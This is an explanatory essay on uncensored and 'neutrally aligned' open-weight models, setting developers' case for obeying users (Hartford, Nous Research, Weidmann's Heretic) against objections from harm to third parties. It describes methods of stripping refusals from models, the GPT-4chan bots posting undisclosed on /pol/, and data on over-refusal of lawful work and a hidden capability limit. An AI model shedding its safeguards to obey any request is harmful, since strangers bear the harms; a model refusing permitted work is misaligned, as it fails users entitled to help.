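# The open-source developers' case that AI models should obey their users, not companies

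## What uncensored models are and how the dispute began

An uncensored model is an AI language model that someone has altered so that it rarely refuses requests. The name comes from the developers who make such models; critics prefer "safety-removed". Since 2023, a loose group of open-source developers has put these models online for anyone to download. These developers argue that a model should follow the person who runs it, and that the company that trained it should not decide what that person may ask. Critics answer that an obedient model can hurt people who never chose to use it. The best-known statement of the developers' case is *Uncensored Models*, a May 2023 essay by the software engineer Eric Hartford.

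### How a model learns to refuse

A language model starts out as a *base model*, which its developer trains on a huge, varied body of text until it can continue almost any passage. *Hermes 3 Technical Report* (Teknium, Quesnelle and Guang, 2024) describes a base model as learning to write news articles, 1990s web code and forum arguments about fictional romances all at once, and says the average user finds such a model hard to control. If a user asks it a question, it may answer, or it may continue with more questions in the same style.

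A model's *weights* are the numbers, set during training, that determine its output. Anyone who has the weights can run the model and change it. The companies behind ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini keep those models' weights on their own servers. An *open-weight model*, such as Meta's Llama or Alibaba's Qwen, has weights that anyone can download.

A developer turns a base model into an assistant by *fine-tuning* it, which means training it further on example conversations, each a request followed by a suitable answer. After enough examples, the model answers questions and follows instructions. It also picks up the style of the example answers, including their tone and length. If some of those answers are apologies and refusals, Hartford explained, the model learns how to refuse, under what circumstances, and in what words.

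This training makes a model likely to refuse certain kinds of request, rather than giving it a list of banned topics to look up, and the habit spreads to similar requests. As a result, the model can refuse too little or too much. NPR, in *These AI models are free, private, and will never say 'no'* (May 2026), reported that the big companies employ large numbers of workers to instruct models when and how to refuse, but that some harmful requests still get through and users complain about refusals of innocuous ones. Refusing innocuous requests is called *over-refusal*. It remains an unsolved problem, and Microsoft AI (2026) called the balance between refusing and complying a key technical challenge in building its MAI-Thinking-1 model.

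A lighter way to steer a finished assistant is the *system prompt*, a set of standing instructions that the model receives before the conversation starts. Teknium, Quesnelle and Guang give the example of telling a model to answer everything in pirate speak. The person who runs the model and writes the system prompt is the *system owner*, who may or may not be the one typing the questions.

### The refusals that open models inherited

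In early 2023, several teams were building free alternatives to ChatGPT on top of open base models. They needed many example answers to train on, and they usually got them by putting questions to ChatGPT and saving its answers. Hartford pointed out that these examples included ChatGPT's refusals, and that models such as Alpaca, Vicuna and WizardLM learned to refuse from them, "like a big brother teaching little brother". A model could therefore refuse requests even if its developers had never decided that it should.

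Hartford took an example from WizardLM's training data. The request is a word puzzle in which the reader is a spy who must hide the message "MEET ME TONIGHT" in the last letters of a list of quotations about success, without alerting any nearby AI. The answer is a refusal, on the grounds that an AI assistant cannot help with illegal or unethical activities, "including espionage". The puzzle has no solution, since the list has five quotations and the message has thirteen letters. A useful answer would have pointed that out, but WizardLM was trained on the refusal.

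This part of Hartford's account is easy to believe because the dataset was public and anyone could find the refusals in it. He also made the broader claim that the open models had inherited ChatGPT's outlook, which he said reflected American popular culture, American law, and a liberal and progressive political slant. His support for this claim is weaker, since he linked to commentary and news stories about bias in ChatGPT rather than measurements of the models that copied it. He also conceded that OpenAI's reasons were a "black box" to him.

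Hartford then retrained WizardLM on data without the refusals and published the result. Others had already done similar work on Vicuna, but Hartford was the one who wrote down the reasons for it. His four arguments concerned cultural variety, legitimate uses, ownership of one's computer, and the freedom to choose which values to add. Thompson (2023) reported in the New York Times article *Uncensored Chatbots Provoke a Fracas Over Free Speech* that Hartford, who was dazzled by ChatGPT but frustrated when it would not answer, started the project after Microsoft laid him off.

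Thompson's article, published that July, brought the dispute to a general audience and showed that the open-source developers also disagreed among themselves. Open Assistant was a chatbot that 13,500 volunteers had helped to build in five months. Its creators found its safety system too cautious because it blocked legitimate questions. Some of the project's leaders wanted to repair the system, but some volunteers wanted no limits at all. One wrote in the project's chat room that the model should repeat a racial slur a thousand times if told to, a deliberately ridiculous and offensive example. Oren Etzioni, a former head of the Allen Institute for AI, told Thompson that the concern about such chatbots was "completely legitimate", and asked what solution would suit a society that prizes free speech.

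### What "uncensored" does and does not mean

The early models were less uncensored than the word suggests. Hartford's group published each model with a *model card*, a page that describes it. The card for Cognitive Computations' *WizardLM-7B-V1.0-Uncensored* warns that an uncensored model "has no guardrails". But the same card also states that the base model, Llama, has "inherent ethical beliefs", so there is no such thing as a truly uncensored model. It describes the model only as "more compliant" than the original.

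The disclaimer was the more accurate of the two. Thompson reported that when The New York Times tested WizardLM-Uncensored, the model turned down some requests, such as one for help with making a bomb. It did describe several ways to hurt people and explain in detail how to take drugs, which ChatGPT wouldn't do when asked similar questions. The result fits what Hartford had told users to expect, which was far fewer refusals but not zero, though a handful of prompts is too few to measure how often the model refuses.

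Some users felt cheated by this. In *Model is not uncensored*, a discussion on the model-sharing site Hugging Face, one of them complained that a later Hartford model had refused a question about making an illegal drug. Hartford replied that the user had misunderstood "uncensored", which meant that the example answers contained no refusals. He said the base model had its own biases and beliefs, which he could not undo. To go further, he would have had to train the model on many examples of unethical answers, which he called "a step I am unwilling to take".

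So Hartford distinguished declining to teach refusal from teaching a model to do wrong, and did only the first. The user fairly objected that the raw base model did not refuse to complete anything, and asked where the refusal had come from. Hartford answered only that he had trained from the base model, not its instruction-tuned version. The project that now carries on his Dolphin models has since claimed in its *Whitepaper · Vision* that, since Llama 2, developers have trained even base models to refuse certain requests, which would explain the refusal. The project gives no evidence for this.

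Other developers in the movement have kept some refusals on purpose. Nous Research, which makes the Hermes models, wrote a test of 166 prompts in 32 categories that usually draw refusals from leading models. *Hermes 4 Technical Report* (Teknium, Jin and colleagues, 2025) gives Hermes 4 a score of 57.1 in its reasoning mode, compared with 21.7 for Llama 3.1 405B and 11.34 for OpenAI's GPT-5. A higher score mostly means fewer refusals, but in three of the categories (specific harm to minors, exploitation and human trafficking, and suicide or self-harm) a model earns the point by refusing.

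If the categories are about equal in size, a model that answered every prompt would score about 91. Hermes 4 scored 57.1, so it must have refused more than a third of the prompts that its makers wanted it to answer. That was still the highest score in the comparison, but xAI's Grok 4 came close with 51.3, and Hermes 4 fell below that, to 43.2, with its reasoning mode off.

Newer tools produce models that are closer to "uncensored" in the plain sense of the word. They modify a finished model rather than its training examples, and NPR described the results in 2026 as models that will never refuse. Even then, "uncensored" describes only how often a model refuses, and a model that answers every question can still have a slant from its training text.

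### The main developers

Hartford founded the group Cognitive Computations, now Quixi AI, and after WizardLM he turned to a series of models called Dolphin. 404 Media's *Andreessen Horowitz Funds Uncensored AI* reported that the venture capital firm supported the work with a grant, which it described as free of pressure to produce a financial return. A later model card, Hartford, Gitter and BlouseJury's *Dolphin 3.0 Llama 3.1 8B*, made its pitch partly to businesses, warning them against relying on models whose versions, system prompts and limits another company controls.

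Hartford and Dolphin have since separated. Quixi AI sends visitors who want Dolphin to a different account. Dolphin's 2026 pitch to investors lists a chief executive called Luke and describes Dolphin as a network that rents out idle graphics processors, with coding models expected to make up about 90 percent of the traffic. Hartford is now chief scientist of LazarusAI, where he made versions of Alibaba's Qwen, including *ReAligned Qwen3.5 2B*, that have less Chinese state censorship and less of the state's framing of events. In May 2026 he announced a new programming language, With, which he hopes will replace much of the software that today's AI runs on.

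Nous Research published Hermes 3 in August 2024 and Hermes 4 a year later. It calls these models "neutrally aligned", which in practice means it trains them to follow the system prompt and the user's instructions exactly. The company's model card for *Hermes 4 14B* uses the slogan "aligned to you". In February 2026 the company launched Hermes Agent, a program that carries out tasks for its user. By May 10, Hermes Agent had overtaken its rival OpenClaw in daily use, according to the DeepLearning.AI newsletter *How Anthropic aligns its models* (2026).

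Venice.ai is an online chat service that brings uncensored models to people who would never download one. Dolphin built models for it and, in the card for *Venice Role Play Uncensored GGUF*, describes one of them as the new default for all Venice users. Dolphin puts the number of Venice users at roughly a million in its own promotional material.

Philipp Emanuel Weidmann developed Heretic, a 2025 tool that automates the removal of refusals from open-weight models. It lets people alter models themselves, without the expertise this once took, instead of relying on models that Hartford had altered. Weidmann told NPR that AI models are tools, comparable to a search engine, and that a "very small set of entities" now decides what is acceptable, creating a "stifling intellectual climate".

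### Obedience, publication and responsibility

The dispute over uncensored models involves at least three questions, and answering one does not settle the others. People on both sides tend to treat them as a single question.

Hartford's essay and the model card for Dolphin 3.0 differ on whom a model should obey. In the essay it is the user, by which Hartford meant one person who owns the computer, runs the model and types the questions. Dolphin 3.0 is meant to give control to the "system owner", who can be someone else. Its card has a sample system prompt for a coding assistant that works only in the language Go. If the user asks for a program in Python, the model is supposed to write it in Go anyway. The example is harmless, but the model obeys the owner at the user's expense. Hartford also didn't want every model to answer everything. In his essay he called it "unarguably a good thing"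 for popular public chatbots to resist dangerous questions.

Another question is who may publish such models. Someone can think that software on a private computer should obey its owner and still object to a website offering a model without refusals to anyone. NPR noted, citing the International AI Safety Report, that platforms such as Hugging Face can limit access to models built for harmful purposes. Weidmann is working to keep Heretic available if the platforms take altered models down. Hartford told Thompson that "nobody can stop this". He may be right, but that is a prediction about enforcement and doesn't settle whether anyone should try.

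Hartford holds the user entirely responsible for the results of using an uncensored model. According to the model card for Quixi AI's *WizardLM-13B-Uncensored*, publishing the model's output is the same as publishing one's own words, and blaming the model makes no more sense than blaming a knife, a gun, a lighter or a car. Yannic Kilcher, a co-founder of Open Assistant, focused on distribution. He told Thompson that ten thousand fake news articles on a hard drive bother nobody and that the harm comes from distributing them, so the remedy lies with the platforms that carry them to an audience. Neither man assigned much of the blame to whoever published the model. Yet in the case of cars, the law holds drivers responsible for their driving and also regulates what manufacturers may sell.

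## The developers' arguments for obeying the user

Hartford's case for obeying the user applied to models that people download and run on their own computers. He thought popular web chatbots should resist dangerous questions, and he noted that refusals give the companies behind them political, legal and public-relations protection.

That distinction is hard to maintain in practice, because anyone can use Dolphin's uncensored model on the Venice.ai website. By Hartford's own standard, a service like that should refuse some questions. His four arguments are stronger for a model run on a private computer than for one offered on a public website.

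### No single set of values is correct

Hartford's first argument is that cultures differ, so Democrats, Republicans, Christians and Muslims all "deserve their model". He wrote that there is no "one true correct alignment", and that even if there were, it need not be OpenAI's. *Alignment* means making a model act on chosen values or instructions, though Hartford mostly uses the word for the limits a company builds in.

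Someone can accept this argument without thinking that all values are equally good. They can believe that ethics has right answers and still doubt that a software company in San Francisco has found them, or that it should decide ethical questions for people in both Cairo and Texas.

In 2023 Hartford had little more than news stories to show that ChatGPT leaned left. Researchers have since measured the lean in many models. Törnberg and Schimmel (2026), in *Political Bias Audits of LLMs Capture Sycophancy to the Inferred Auditor*, gave three political questionnaires to six models, including GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5. All six leaned left on all three. *PoliticsBench* (2026) used role-play instead and found the same lean in seven of eight models. The eighth, Grok, leaned slightly right, but the result wasn't statistically significant. *Grokipedia vs Wikipedia* (2026), which summarises earlier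 studies, describes the evidence on Grok as mixed. So Hartford was right about the direction, but the lean isn't unique to American companies' models. China's DeepSeek-R1 tied for furthest left on one of the three questionnaires.

The same models answered very differently when the question began with a sentence identifying the asker as a conservative Republican. Törnberg and Schimmel used 500 survey questions that divide the American parties. By default, the models' answers were closer to Democrats' than to Republicans' on 70 to 77 percent of them. With the extra sentence, the share fell to between 14 and 43 percent. Calling the asker a progressive Democrat changed much less. When asked who was likely to be asking a question that didn't identify the asker, the models nearly always named a researcher, pollster or academic. Törnberg and Schimmel conclude that part of the measured slant comes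 from models fitting their answers to the academic they presume is asking.

Mainstream models already give fairly Republican answers to users who say they are Republican, so a separate Republican model is less necessary than it seemed in 2023. But a model that changes its answers to please each user doesn't share any user's values.

Political slant also shows up in what models refuse. For *Are LLMs Stifling Political Speech?* (2026), the Oversight Board, an independent body that reviews Meta's content decisions, tested ten models from six companies in March 2026. It asked them for protest flyers and satirical limericks about leaders and governments in ten places. The models refused 14 percent of the requests about places that tolerate such criticism, such as Chile and the UK, and 34 percent about places that punish it, such as Thailand and Saudi Arabia. All the requests came from Australia,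 where those places' laws don't apply.

Claude Sonnet 4.5 wrote all five flyers requested against Donald Trump and none of the five against Xi Jinping. Gemini 3 Flash and Grok 4 Fast refused nothing in this part of the test. The Board could not tell whether the pattern came from the training text, from deliberate limits or from both. Either way, the pattern supports Hartford's complaint that people live with limits nobody in their own country chose, and here the values are not even American.

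The argument supports a choice of models, and some groups would choose more refusals. A religious school, for example, might want a model that won't write erotica. Changing a model to address one complaint can also leave others unaddressed. Microsoft and Perplexity each released a version of a DeepSeek model with less Chinese censorship, but Interconnects' *What people get wrong about the leading Chinese open models* reported only minor changes on US political speech. Microsoft's version had more outright refusals than any other model built on DeepSeek V3.

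It is also unclear who speaks for a group. *On the importance of Open Source AI* (Belshaw, 2026) describes a project, backed by the AI researcher Yann LeCun, to help partners build "sovereign models" that fit their national and cultural needs. A Thai government could claim that respect for the king is a national value and build a model that refuses to criticize him. A Thai critic of the king would then be better off with xAI's Grok.

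### Refusals block lawful work

Hartford's second argument is that refusals get in the way of legitimate uses. A novelist whose characters torture and murder people needs a model that will write those scenes, and he pointed to *Game of Thrones* as popular fiction full of them. He also defended erotic role-play, which is legal whether or not others approve of it. He defended curiosity too, writing that wanting to know how to build a bomb is "completely different from actually building and using one".

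The bomb is his weakest example. Earlier in the essay he said that spreading such information "is not a worthy goal", and a model can't reliably tell a curious user from one who plans to build a bomb. The novelist is a much better example because the murder is fictional.

Few people have measured how often models refuse requests involving fiction. In the Hermes 4 report, Teknium and colleagues wrote that GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1 frequently added disclaimers about being an AI, or reworked the answer to fit their safety rules, even when the prompt was clearly fictional. They called this "policy rigidity". But they were describing competitors to their own product, and they gave no counts.

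The evidence from cybersecurity is better. *Defensive Refusal Bias* (Campbell, Kale and colleagues, 2026) examines 2,390 requests from a competition in which student teams defend live computer systems against professional attackers. Every request was legitimate, but the models refused 12.2 percent of them. They refused 43.8 percent of requests for help with system hardening, which means closing a system's weak points. When students said they had permission, the models refused 21.8 percent of requests, compared with 11.6 percent when students didn't. When the researchers removed the statements of permission, the refusal rate for the same requests fell from 21.8 to 13.7 percent.

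This is close to the situation Hartford had in mind, where the user knows the work is lawful but cannot convince the model. The finding is limited because the study counted vague, generic advice as a refusal, which raises the figures, and because its three models date from 2024.

Newer models do better on ordinary requests, but some have filters outside the model that cause a similar problem. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5*, from June 2026, describes classifiers, separate AI systems that look for possible misuse. When one flags a request to Fable 5, an older model answers instead. Anthropic tuned the classifiers to be cautious, accepting that they would catch harmless requests. They trigger in fewer than 5 percent of sessions on average but cover most requests about biology and chemistry.

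Outside testers found that this varies widely by subject, so a low average is little help to a biologist. According to *Claude's Benchmark Problems*, from the DeepLearning.AI newsletter, the testing firm Artificial Analysis saw the older model take over on roughly 8 percent of its tasks, while Vals AI, another tester, reported refusals on nearly 100 percent of biology and cybersecurity questions. In its safety report for Fable 5, Anthropic says the model itself very rarely over-refused in the other areas it tested. Anthropic reported fewer mistaken blocks for the later Fable 5.1 than at Fable 5's launch, but it still chose to block some harmless uses for safety.

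Whether a model will write contentious material depends mostly on which company made it. SpeechMap, an open research project, measures how often models complete requests for such material. Grok 4.20 completed 98.2 percent in its reasoning mode, while Anthropic's models averaged 39.3 percent. These scores are rough because another AI model judges the responses, and changing that judge was enough to lower Anthropic's average from 42.9 percent. SpeechMap also counts every refusal, including any that most people would approve of.

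The Future of Free Speech, a research group, found that refusals of controversial content had declined since 2024, though models remained inconsistent. The 2023 complaint still holds for some models and professions. But a writer who finds Claude too cautious can now switch to Grok without modifying a model, so writers have less need for uncensored models.

### The owner of the computer

The third and simplest argument is that "It's my computer, it should do what I want." Hartford argued that his toaster toasts when he wants and his knife cuts what he wants, so he saw no reason why a program on his own machine should choose which questions to answer.

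When a downloaded model refuses a request, the company that made it is still deciding what happens on someone else's computer, in a situation it can't see. This differs from a ChatGPT refusal, in which OpenAI declines to do something on its own computers.

Even with ordinary tools, ownership doesn't settle whether the tool must do everything its owner wants. Some photocopiers won't copy banknotes, and few people think this wrongs the owner. The ownership argument gives people a good claim to alter a model they already have. That is less than the movement wants, because the argument doesn't show that Meta must supply a model without refusals or that anyone should give altered models to strangers.

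The argument from ownership ("my computer") is about the rights of owners, so it can also conflict with the argument from culture, which is about the rights of groups ("every demographic" having its model). Suppose a church makes a model that refuses certain questions, and a member downloads it and removes those refusals. The member can appeal to ownership, and the church can appeal to the group's claim to its own values. If the church installs the model on computers it owns in its school, it can appeal to both arguments, and a pupil using the model can appeal to neither.

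The model card for Dolphin 3.0 has the same problem. Hartford and colleagues call the model "an extension of your will", but "you" means the system owner. In their example, the owner tells a coding assistant to write in Go, and the user asks for A*, a standard method for finding the shortest route, in Python. The model can't follow both instructions, and it follows the owner's.

How much this matters depends on who wrote the system prompt and who typed the question. If one programmer did both, they have overruled only themselves and can delete the rule. If an employer wrote the prompt because all the company's software is in Go, the employee gets something they didn't ask for but can probably use. If the owner sells the assistant to the public, a customer may need Python and be unable to change the rule or even see it. That customer can at least see that the code is in Go, but might never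 notice if a rule made the assistant leave out a rival's lower price.

Dolphin moves control of the rules from the big AI companies to the business that runs the model. This may do nothing for the business's customers, who are still using a model that follows somebody else's rules, as Hartford was with ChatGPT in 2023.

### Composable alignment

Hartford's fourth argument is about *composable alignment*, his term for letting people add their own values to a model. A developer would start with a model that follows instructions and has no refusals, and anyone who wanted limits would add them. Without such a model, he argued, "we have nothing to build alignment on top of".

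A company can adjust a model's limits without a refusal-free model, so this claim is too strong as a statement of what is possible. SpeechMap reported that xAI edited Grok 4 Fast's system prompt after poor results, and that completed requests in reasoning mode rose from 77.5 to 94.1 percent. Anthropic's classifiers are outside the model, and the company can lift them for chosen customers.

But outsiders find it harder to remove a model's limits than to add them. In the Oversight Board's test, the system prompt told every model to follow the user's instructions exactly, yet the models still refused a third of the requests for flyers and limericks about restrictive countries. The Board warned that businesses may find it hard to override restrictions in the model they build on. Hartford's argument is sound if he means that a model without refusals is convenient for other developers to build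 on. That is a stronger reason to supply it to people who will add limits than to people who won't. Hartford also conceded in his own model card that Llama came with ethical beliefs, so the model would not be a blank slate.

### Neutral alignment and RefusalBench

Nous Research built its "neutrally aligned" Hermes models on a similar plan. In the Hermes 3 report, Teknium and colleagues explain that the model tries to adopt whatever world view the system prompt contains. "Neutral" therefore describes how Nous treats the people who run its models, not the models' output, which can be as partisan as those people like. With an empty system prompt, the largest Hermes 3 model doesn't necessarily behave like a helpful assistant.

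The report also argues for leaving limits out of the model because a language model can do very little by itself and acts on the world only through the systems people build around it. On this view, safeguards belong in those systems, while limits inside the model close off lines of thought. For Hermes, the report says, "there is no such thing as latent thoughtcrime". This position was reasonable for a chatbot in 2024, but it puts a heavy burden on whoever builds the surrounding system. Since the launch of Hermes Agent, that includes Nous itself.

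Nous wrote a test of refusals, RefusalBench, for Hermes 4. Claude Sonnet 4 judged which answers were refusals, and the published scores average five runs. The smallest Hermes 4 scored 74.3 in reasoning mode, compared with 57.1 for the largest and 42.2 for Alibaba's Qwen3 14B. Sonnet 4 scored 17, and OpenAI's open-weight gpt-oss-20b came last with 4.79.

Nous Research presents Hermes 4's high score as proof that the model conforms to "your values", but the test doesn't take any user's values into account. Someone who wanted a model to refuse questions about weapons would count a high score against the model. In the three categories where refusing earns the point, Nous applied its own values regardless of what the user might want.

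The single score also doesn't show how a model did on those three categories. An unrelated biology test with the same name, *RefusalBench* (2026), avoids this problem by keeping 15 prompts that a model should refuse separate from its main set of 141. By its standard, a well-aligned model refuses at least 95 percent of the 15, so readers can see whether a model that answers freely also refuses the prompts it should.

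### The argument from power

Weidmann objects to a few companies deciding what is acceptable, an argument that does not rely on claims about culture or ownership. He told NPR that it "will lock in power structure forever" if the powerful have unrestricted models and nobody else does.

Anthropic's June 2026 release comes close to what he describes. The company sold one underlying model under two names. The public got Fable 5, with the classifiers, while a small group of cyberdefenders and infrastructure providers got Mythos 5, with some safeguards lifted, through a programme run with the US government. Anthropic says the restrictions keep dangerous hacking skills from criminals, and it plans to widen access, but for now the company and the government choose who gets Mythos 5.

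Fable 5 also came with a limit that users would not have seen. Willison (2026), in *If Claude Fable stops helping you, you'll never know*, quoted Anthropic's plan to make the model less effective at helping to develop advanced AI models. The company cited the danger of AI speeding up its own development, but the limit would also have hampered Anthropic's competitors. Anthropic estimated that it would affect about 0.03 percent of traffic. After an outcry from researchers, the company reversed the policy, and Zvi, in *Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5*, quoted its promise that users would see every such intervention.

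In *AI Alignment Is Censorship*, Wang and Göksel make the general point more carefully than Weidmann. They argue that debates about AI safety focus on models or users becoming too powerful, and neglect the companies that make the models and the states that pressure those companies. They report that in the months before the 2024 US election, OpenAI instructed ChatGPT in its system prompt to refuse general questions about how to vote. The researchers Sarah Ball and Phil Hackemann share the concern, and discuss in MCML's *Digdeep Podcast* (2026) how the mechanisms that protect people from harmful content can also be used for censorship.

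The danger is real, but it is less clear that uncensored models would prevent it. Removing the refusals from an open-weight model doesn't make it as capable as Mythos 5. NPR reported that open-weight models are less than a year behind the best closed ones. The lock-in won't be permanent if that gap closes, but if it persists, powerful organisations will keep their advantage because their models are better, whatever anyone does about refusals.

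Wang and Göksel accept that censorship isn't always objectionable, and their proposals include public reporting of limits and a way to appeal them. Publicity has a better record so far. It led Anthropic to reverse its hidden limit, and outside testing led xAI to loosen Grok. But publicity depends on disclosure, and researchers learned of the hidden limit from Anthropic's own 319-page report.

### Obeying the user and serving the user

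These arguments mostly assume that a model that obeys its user serves that user's interests. Samuel Hunter, a senior scientist at NCITE, a US counterterrorism research consortium, gave NPR a reason to doubt this. He described altered models with a "bubbly persona" that greet a plan to make a bomb as a great idea. He worried that such a model, which obeys its user completely, might encourage someone with no other social connection "down a darker path".

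A model could answer a question without praising the user's plan, and Hunter's remark is an anecdote that doesn't show that removing refusals makes a model more enthusiastic. Mainstream models flatter people too, as the shifting political answers in Törnberg and Schimmel's study suggest. But unlike a model without refusals, a mainstream model may still refuse when the plan becomes dangerous.

An owner can ask a model for less flattery. Teknium and colleagues report that when Nous gave several models a system prompt against flattery, most changed only their surface politeness, while Hermes 4's reasoning included an explicit aim to be less deferential. This is useful to someone who knows they want to be contradicted, but the lonely person in Hunter's example is unlikely to write that system prompt.

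Hartford replies bluntly to all this in his essay: "I do not want it arguing with me." For most requests, obeying users serves them well, because adults usually know their own interests better than a distant company does, and the company has interests of its own, such as avoiding lawsuits. The students Campbell and colleagues studied gained nothing from the refusals they met.

Obeying the user works badly in a crisis, and Nous seems to agree. Nous's RefusalBench rewards refusals in three categories, including suicide and self-harm, where the person at risk is often the user. A developer who makes that exception has accepted that a model should sometimes disobey its user for the user's own sake.

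## The objection from harm to people other than the user

An exception for suicide and self-harm protects the user, but most critics of uncensored models worry more about *third parties*, people affected by the model's output who neither use the model nor made it. They argue that adults can accept risks for themselves but not for strangers. Since some requests put other people at risk, they conclude that the user's consent can't justify obeying the user in every case.

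This conclusion rules out only the view that the user's wishes should always decide what a model does. It leaves open which requests a model should refuse, who should decide, and whether refusals are the best way to protect anyone. Hartford's ownership argument doesn't answer the objection, because the rights that come with owning a computer don't include rights over other people.

### Loyal but not too loyal

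In *Aligned with Whom?*, Korinek and Balwit (2022) call an AI system *directly aligned* if it pursues its operator's goals regardless of the effect on others, and *socially aligned* if it also takes into account everyone it affects. The difference is whether the system accounts for what economists call *externalities*, which are effects on people who didn't agree to them and aren't compensated. An uncensored model that works as advertised is directly aligned but not socially aligned.

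An effect on a third party isn't enough to justify a refusal. A model that improves one person's job application lowers the other applicants' chances, but hardly anyone thinks it should refuse to help. The objection therefore needs an account of which harms count. Korinek and Balwit would hold AI systems to the choices that a society broadly agrees on, such as saving lives, rather than to a complete ranking of every option, which no society has. People who disagree may still agree to leave one another free, and Korinek and Balwit consider such freedoms an important value in open societies. They also warn that a well-meaning person who misjudges what society wants and imposes that judgment becomes a dictator. Hartford makes a similar complaint about OpenAI.

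In their chapter on alignment in *The Ethics of Advanced AI Assistants* (2024), Gabriel and Keeling say assistants should be "loyal but not too loyal". They describe a four-way relationship between the assistant, the user, the developer and society, and consider an assistant misaligned if it disproportionately favours one of them at another's expense. It could do this by helping a user to dominate other people, but also by manipulating the user for the developer's benefit or restricting the user too much for the sake of a collective goal.

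They are much less troubled when a system favours the user over the developer, for example by protecting privacy in a way that costs the company money. This matters for uncensored models because, as Hartford noted, some refusals protect the company from lawsuits and bad press. If a refusal protects nobody else, the third-party argument is no reason to keep it.

More recent work focuses on what developers owe their users. *AI Alignment and Fiduciary Obligation* (2026) argues that they plausibly have duties of loyalty, care, good faith and candour, like those a lawyer owes a client. A developer with a duty of candour could hardly make a model secretly worse at some users' work, as Anthropic planned to do with Fable 5. But a lawyer's duty of loyalty doesn't include helping a client commit fraud, so even strong duties to users don't remove the objection.

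*Personalisation within bounds* (Kirk and colleagues, 2023) proposes three levels of rules. The company that provides the model must block output that is very likely to be illegal, such as terrorist content and threats of violence. That company, or a business that builds an application on the model, may add further limits. Users can then choose whatever they like within those limits, and nobody can override a rule from a higher level.

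Kirk and colleagues saw that open models would strain this scheme, since anyone with enough skill and computing power could build their own system. Hartford's ideal user is the extreme case, because someone who runs an altered model at home occupies every level of the scheme as provider, application builder and user.

### The GPT-4chan affair

An early case came in June 2022, before ChatGPT existed. Yannic Kilcher, who later co-founded Open Assistant, took an open model called GPT-J and trained it further on 134.5 million posts from /pol/, a 4chan board notorious for racism and conspiracy theories (Mellor, 2022, *This breaches every principle of human research ethics*). GPT-4chan wasn't an uncensored model in Hartford's sense, because GPT-J had no refusals to remove and Kilcher had taught it to write abuse. But it did what its owner wanted, and other people had to read the output.

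Kilcher set up ten bots that used the model to post on /pol/ without telling its users. In two 24-hour periods the bots wrote about 30,000 posts, a tenth of everything posted on the board. Users started threads to work out who was responsible, and some suspected a government agent. Users were still accusing one another of being bots after Kilcher had stopped his bots.

He also released the trained model, the code to run it on a server, and a website where anyone could try it, according to Andrey Kurenkov in The Gradient (2022). He withheld the code for the bots, and in the model card he strongly recommended against using the model in the real world without strict limits.

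Lauren Oakden-Rayner, an AI safety researcher at the University of Adelaide, objected that Kilcher had experimented on people without their consent. She pointed out that the forum had many underage users, as well as members of the groups the posts abused, and said no research ethics board would have approved the experiment. Hundreds of researchers later signed a statement condemning the deployment.

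Kilcher called the project a prank and said people on /pol/ expected bots and very bad language. He asked critics for "an actual, concrete instance" of harm, or even a likely one that older models couldn't have caused. One critic answered that a polluter could make the same demand about lung cancer, since nobody can trace a particular case to a particular chimney.

The pollution comparison explains how the bots could have done real harm without leaving an identifiable victim, but it doesn't show that they did, and they wrote only one in ten of the posts on the board. Oakden-Rayner's objection doesn't depend on whether the posts did harm, because it is that the people on /pol/ hadn't agreed to take part.

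Publishing the model raises a different problem, because Kilcher had no control over what other people did with it. They downloaded it more than 1,400 times before Hugging Face removed it. Kurenkov argued that Kilcher had completed the first several steps for anyone who wanted to build a hate-speech bot. Kilcher could have asked researchers to email him for the model, as he did for the records of the bots' conversations. But he had contacted Hugging Face before the release, when the site had no way to restrict access. Hugging Face hurriedly built one, then blocked the model indefinitely because, as The Algorithmic Bridge reported, it couldn't find a way to ensure people used the model only for research.

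### The developers' replies

Hartford's essay says little about third parties. In a follow-up, *GPT-4's rebuttal to Uncensored Models*, he had OpenAI's model respond to the essay. He expected it to be more civil than his human opponents, whom he accused of "shrill demagoguery". GPT-4 wrote that people could use uncensored models to spread misinformation, incite violence or harass others. Its response raised the question of what would happen if a hate group wanted its own model, and rejected the comparison with a toaster because AI can have much wider effects on society.

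Hartford then asked GPT-4 for a defence of the essay as well. The defence it generated was that society should educate users and punish misuse, but leave the tool alone. Hartford concluded that both sides had some validity but that his argument was "stronger and, of course, correct".

GPT-4's defence isn't evidence for Hartford's position, because the model will argue either side on request. Its comparison of AI to driving, where "we establish rules and guidelines" and hold people accountable if they break them, also supports more regulation than Hartford may have wanted. Driving rules exist largely to protect other people on the road, and they include licences, which drivers need even if they have done nothing wrong.

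The defence relies on Hartford's principle that users are responsible for what they do with a model, as they are with a knife or a car. In practice, this leaves the law to deal with harm after it happens, which works if someone notices the harm, the police can find the culprit, and a court can offer a worthwhile remedy.

Users can still be liable for harm they cause with a model in private. NPR pointed out that open-weight models work without the internet, so their developers can't monitor what people ask. But a threatening letter still reaches somebody, and the police can investigate it whether a person or a model wrote it. Liability works less well if the sender is anonymous and abroad, or if the harm is spread across so many people that no single victim has a case worth bringing. It works worst when nobody can undo the harm. Punishing a bomber does nothing for the dead, and the threat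 of prison does little to deter someone who expects to die in the attack.

A user can also be fully responsible without everyone else being blameless. A reader of The Algorithmic Bridge made the best case against this. He wrote that if he used GPT-4chan to harm someone, the responsibility "would lie solely with me", and that releasing a model violates nobody's rights until a specific person suffers. The argument is serious because another adult's free choice comes between the publication and the harm. But people don't usually excuse a shopkeeper who sells a knife to a customer shouting about whom he plans to stab. Someone who publishes a model for everybody knows less than that shopkeeper about any one user, but still knows something about users in general.

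Kilcher told Thompson in 2023 that he was sure there would be "some bad actors doing bad stuff" with Open Assistant, but thought the pros outweighed the cons. He may be right overall, but the people who choose to use the model get most of the benefits, and many of the harms fall on others.

His main reply is that the harm lies in distribution. This counts against his own project of the previous year, since he distributed 30,000 posts. The reply works well for propaganda, which needs an audience and usually a platform, and the platform can remove it. It works less well for a cruel message to one person, which needs neither, and it fails for instructions that someone follows in private.

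The distinction also matters less once models can act. A program like Hermes Agent could write and send a message before the user has read it. In September 2025, after releasing its own agent, OpenAI added a rule that the model should minimize irreversible actions and disclose them (*Model Release Notes*, 2026).

Weidmann told NPR that criminal use is "a corollary of what AI models are: namely, tools". His comparison with search engines is fair for facts that anyone can find online, where the important question is how much a model adds to what people could already do. But unlike a search engine, which finds existing pages, a model can write something new about a particular person, in that person's style. Search engines also have limits that protect third parties. In the European Union, for example, people can ask them to remove some results about themselves.

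The remaining reply is that nobody can stop any of this. Hartford compared uncensored chatbots to the printing press and the car, and added that "maybe you could have pushed it off another decade or two". That is a large concession, because a ten-year delay would matter a great deal to anyone harmed in that time and would give other people time to prepare.

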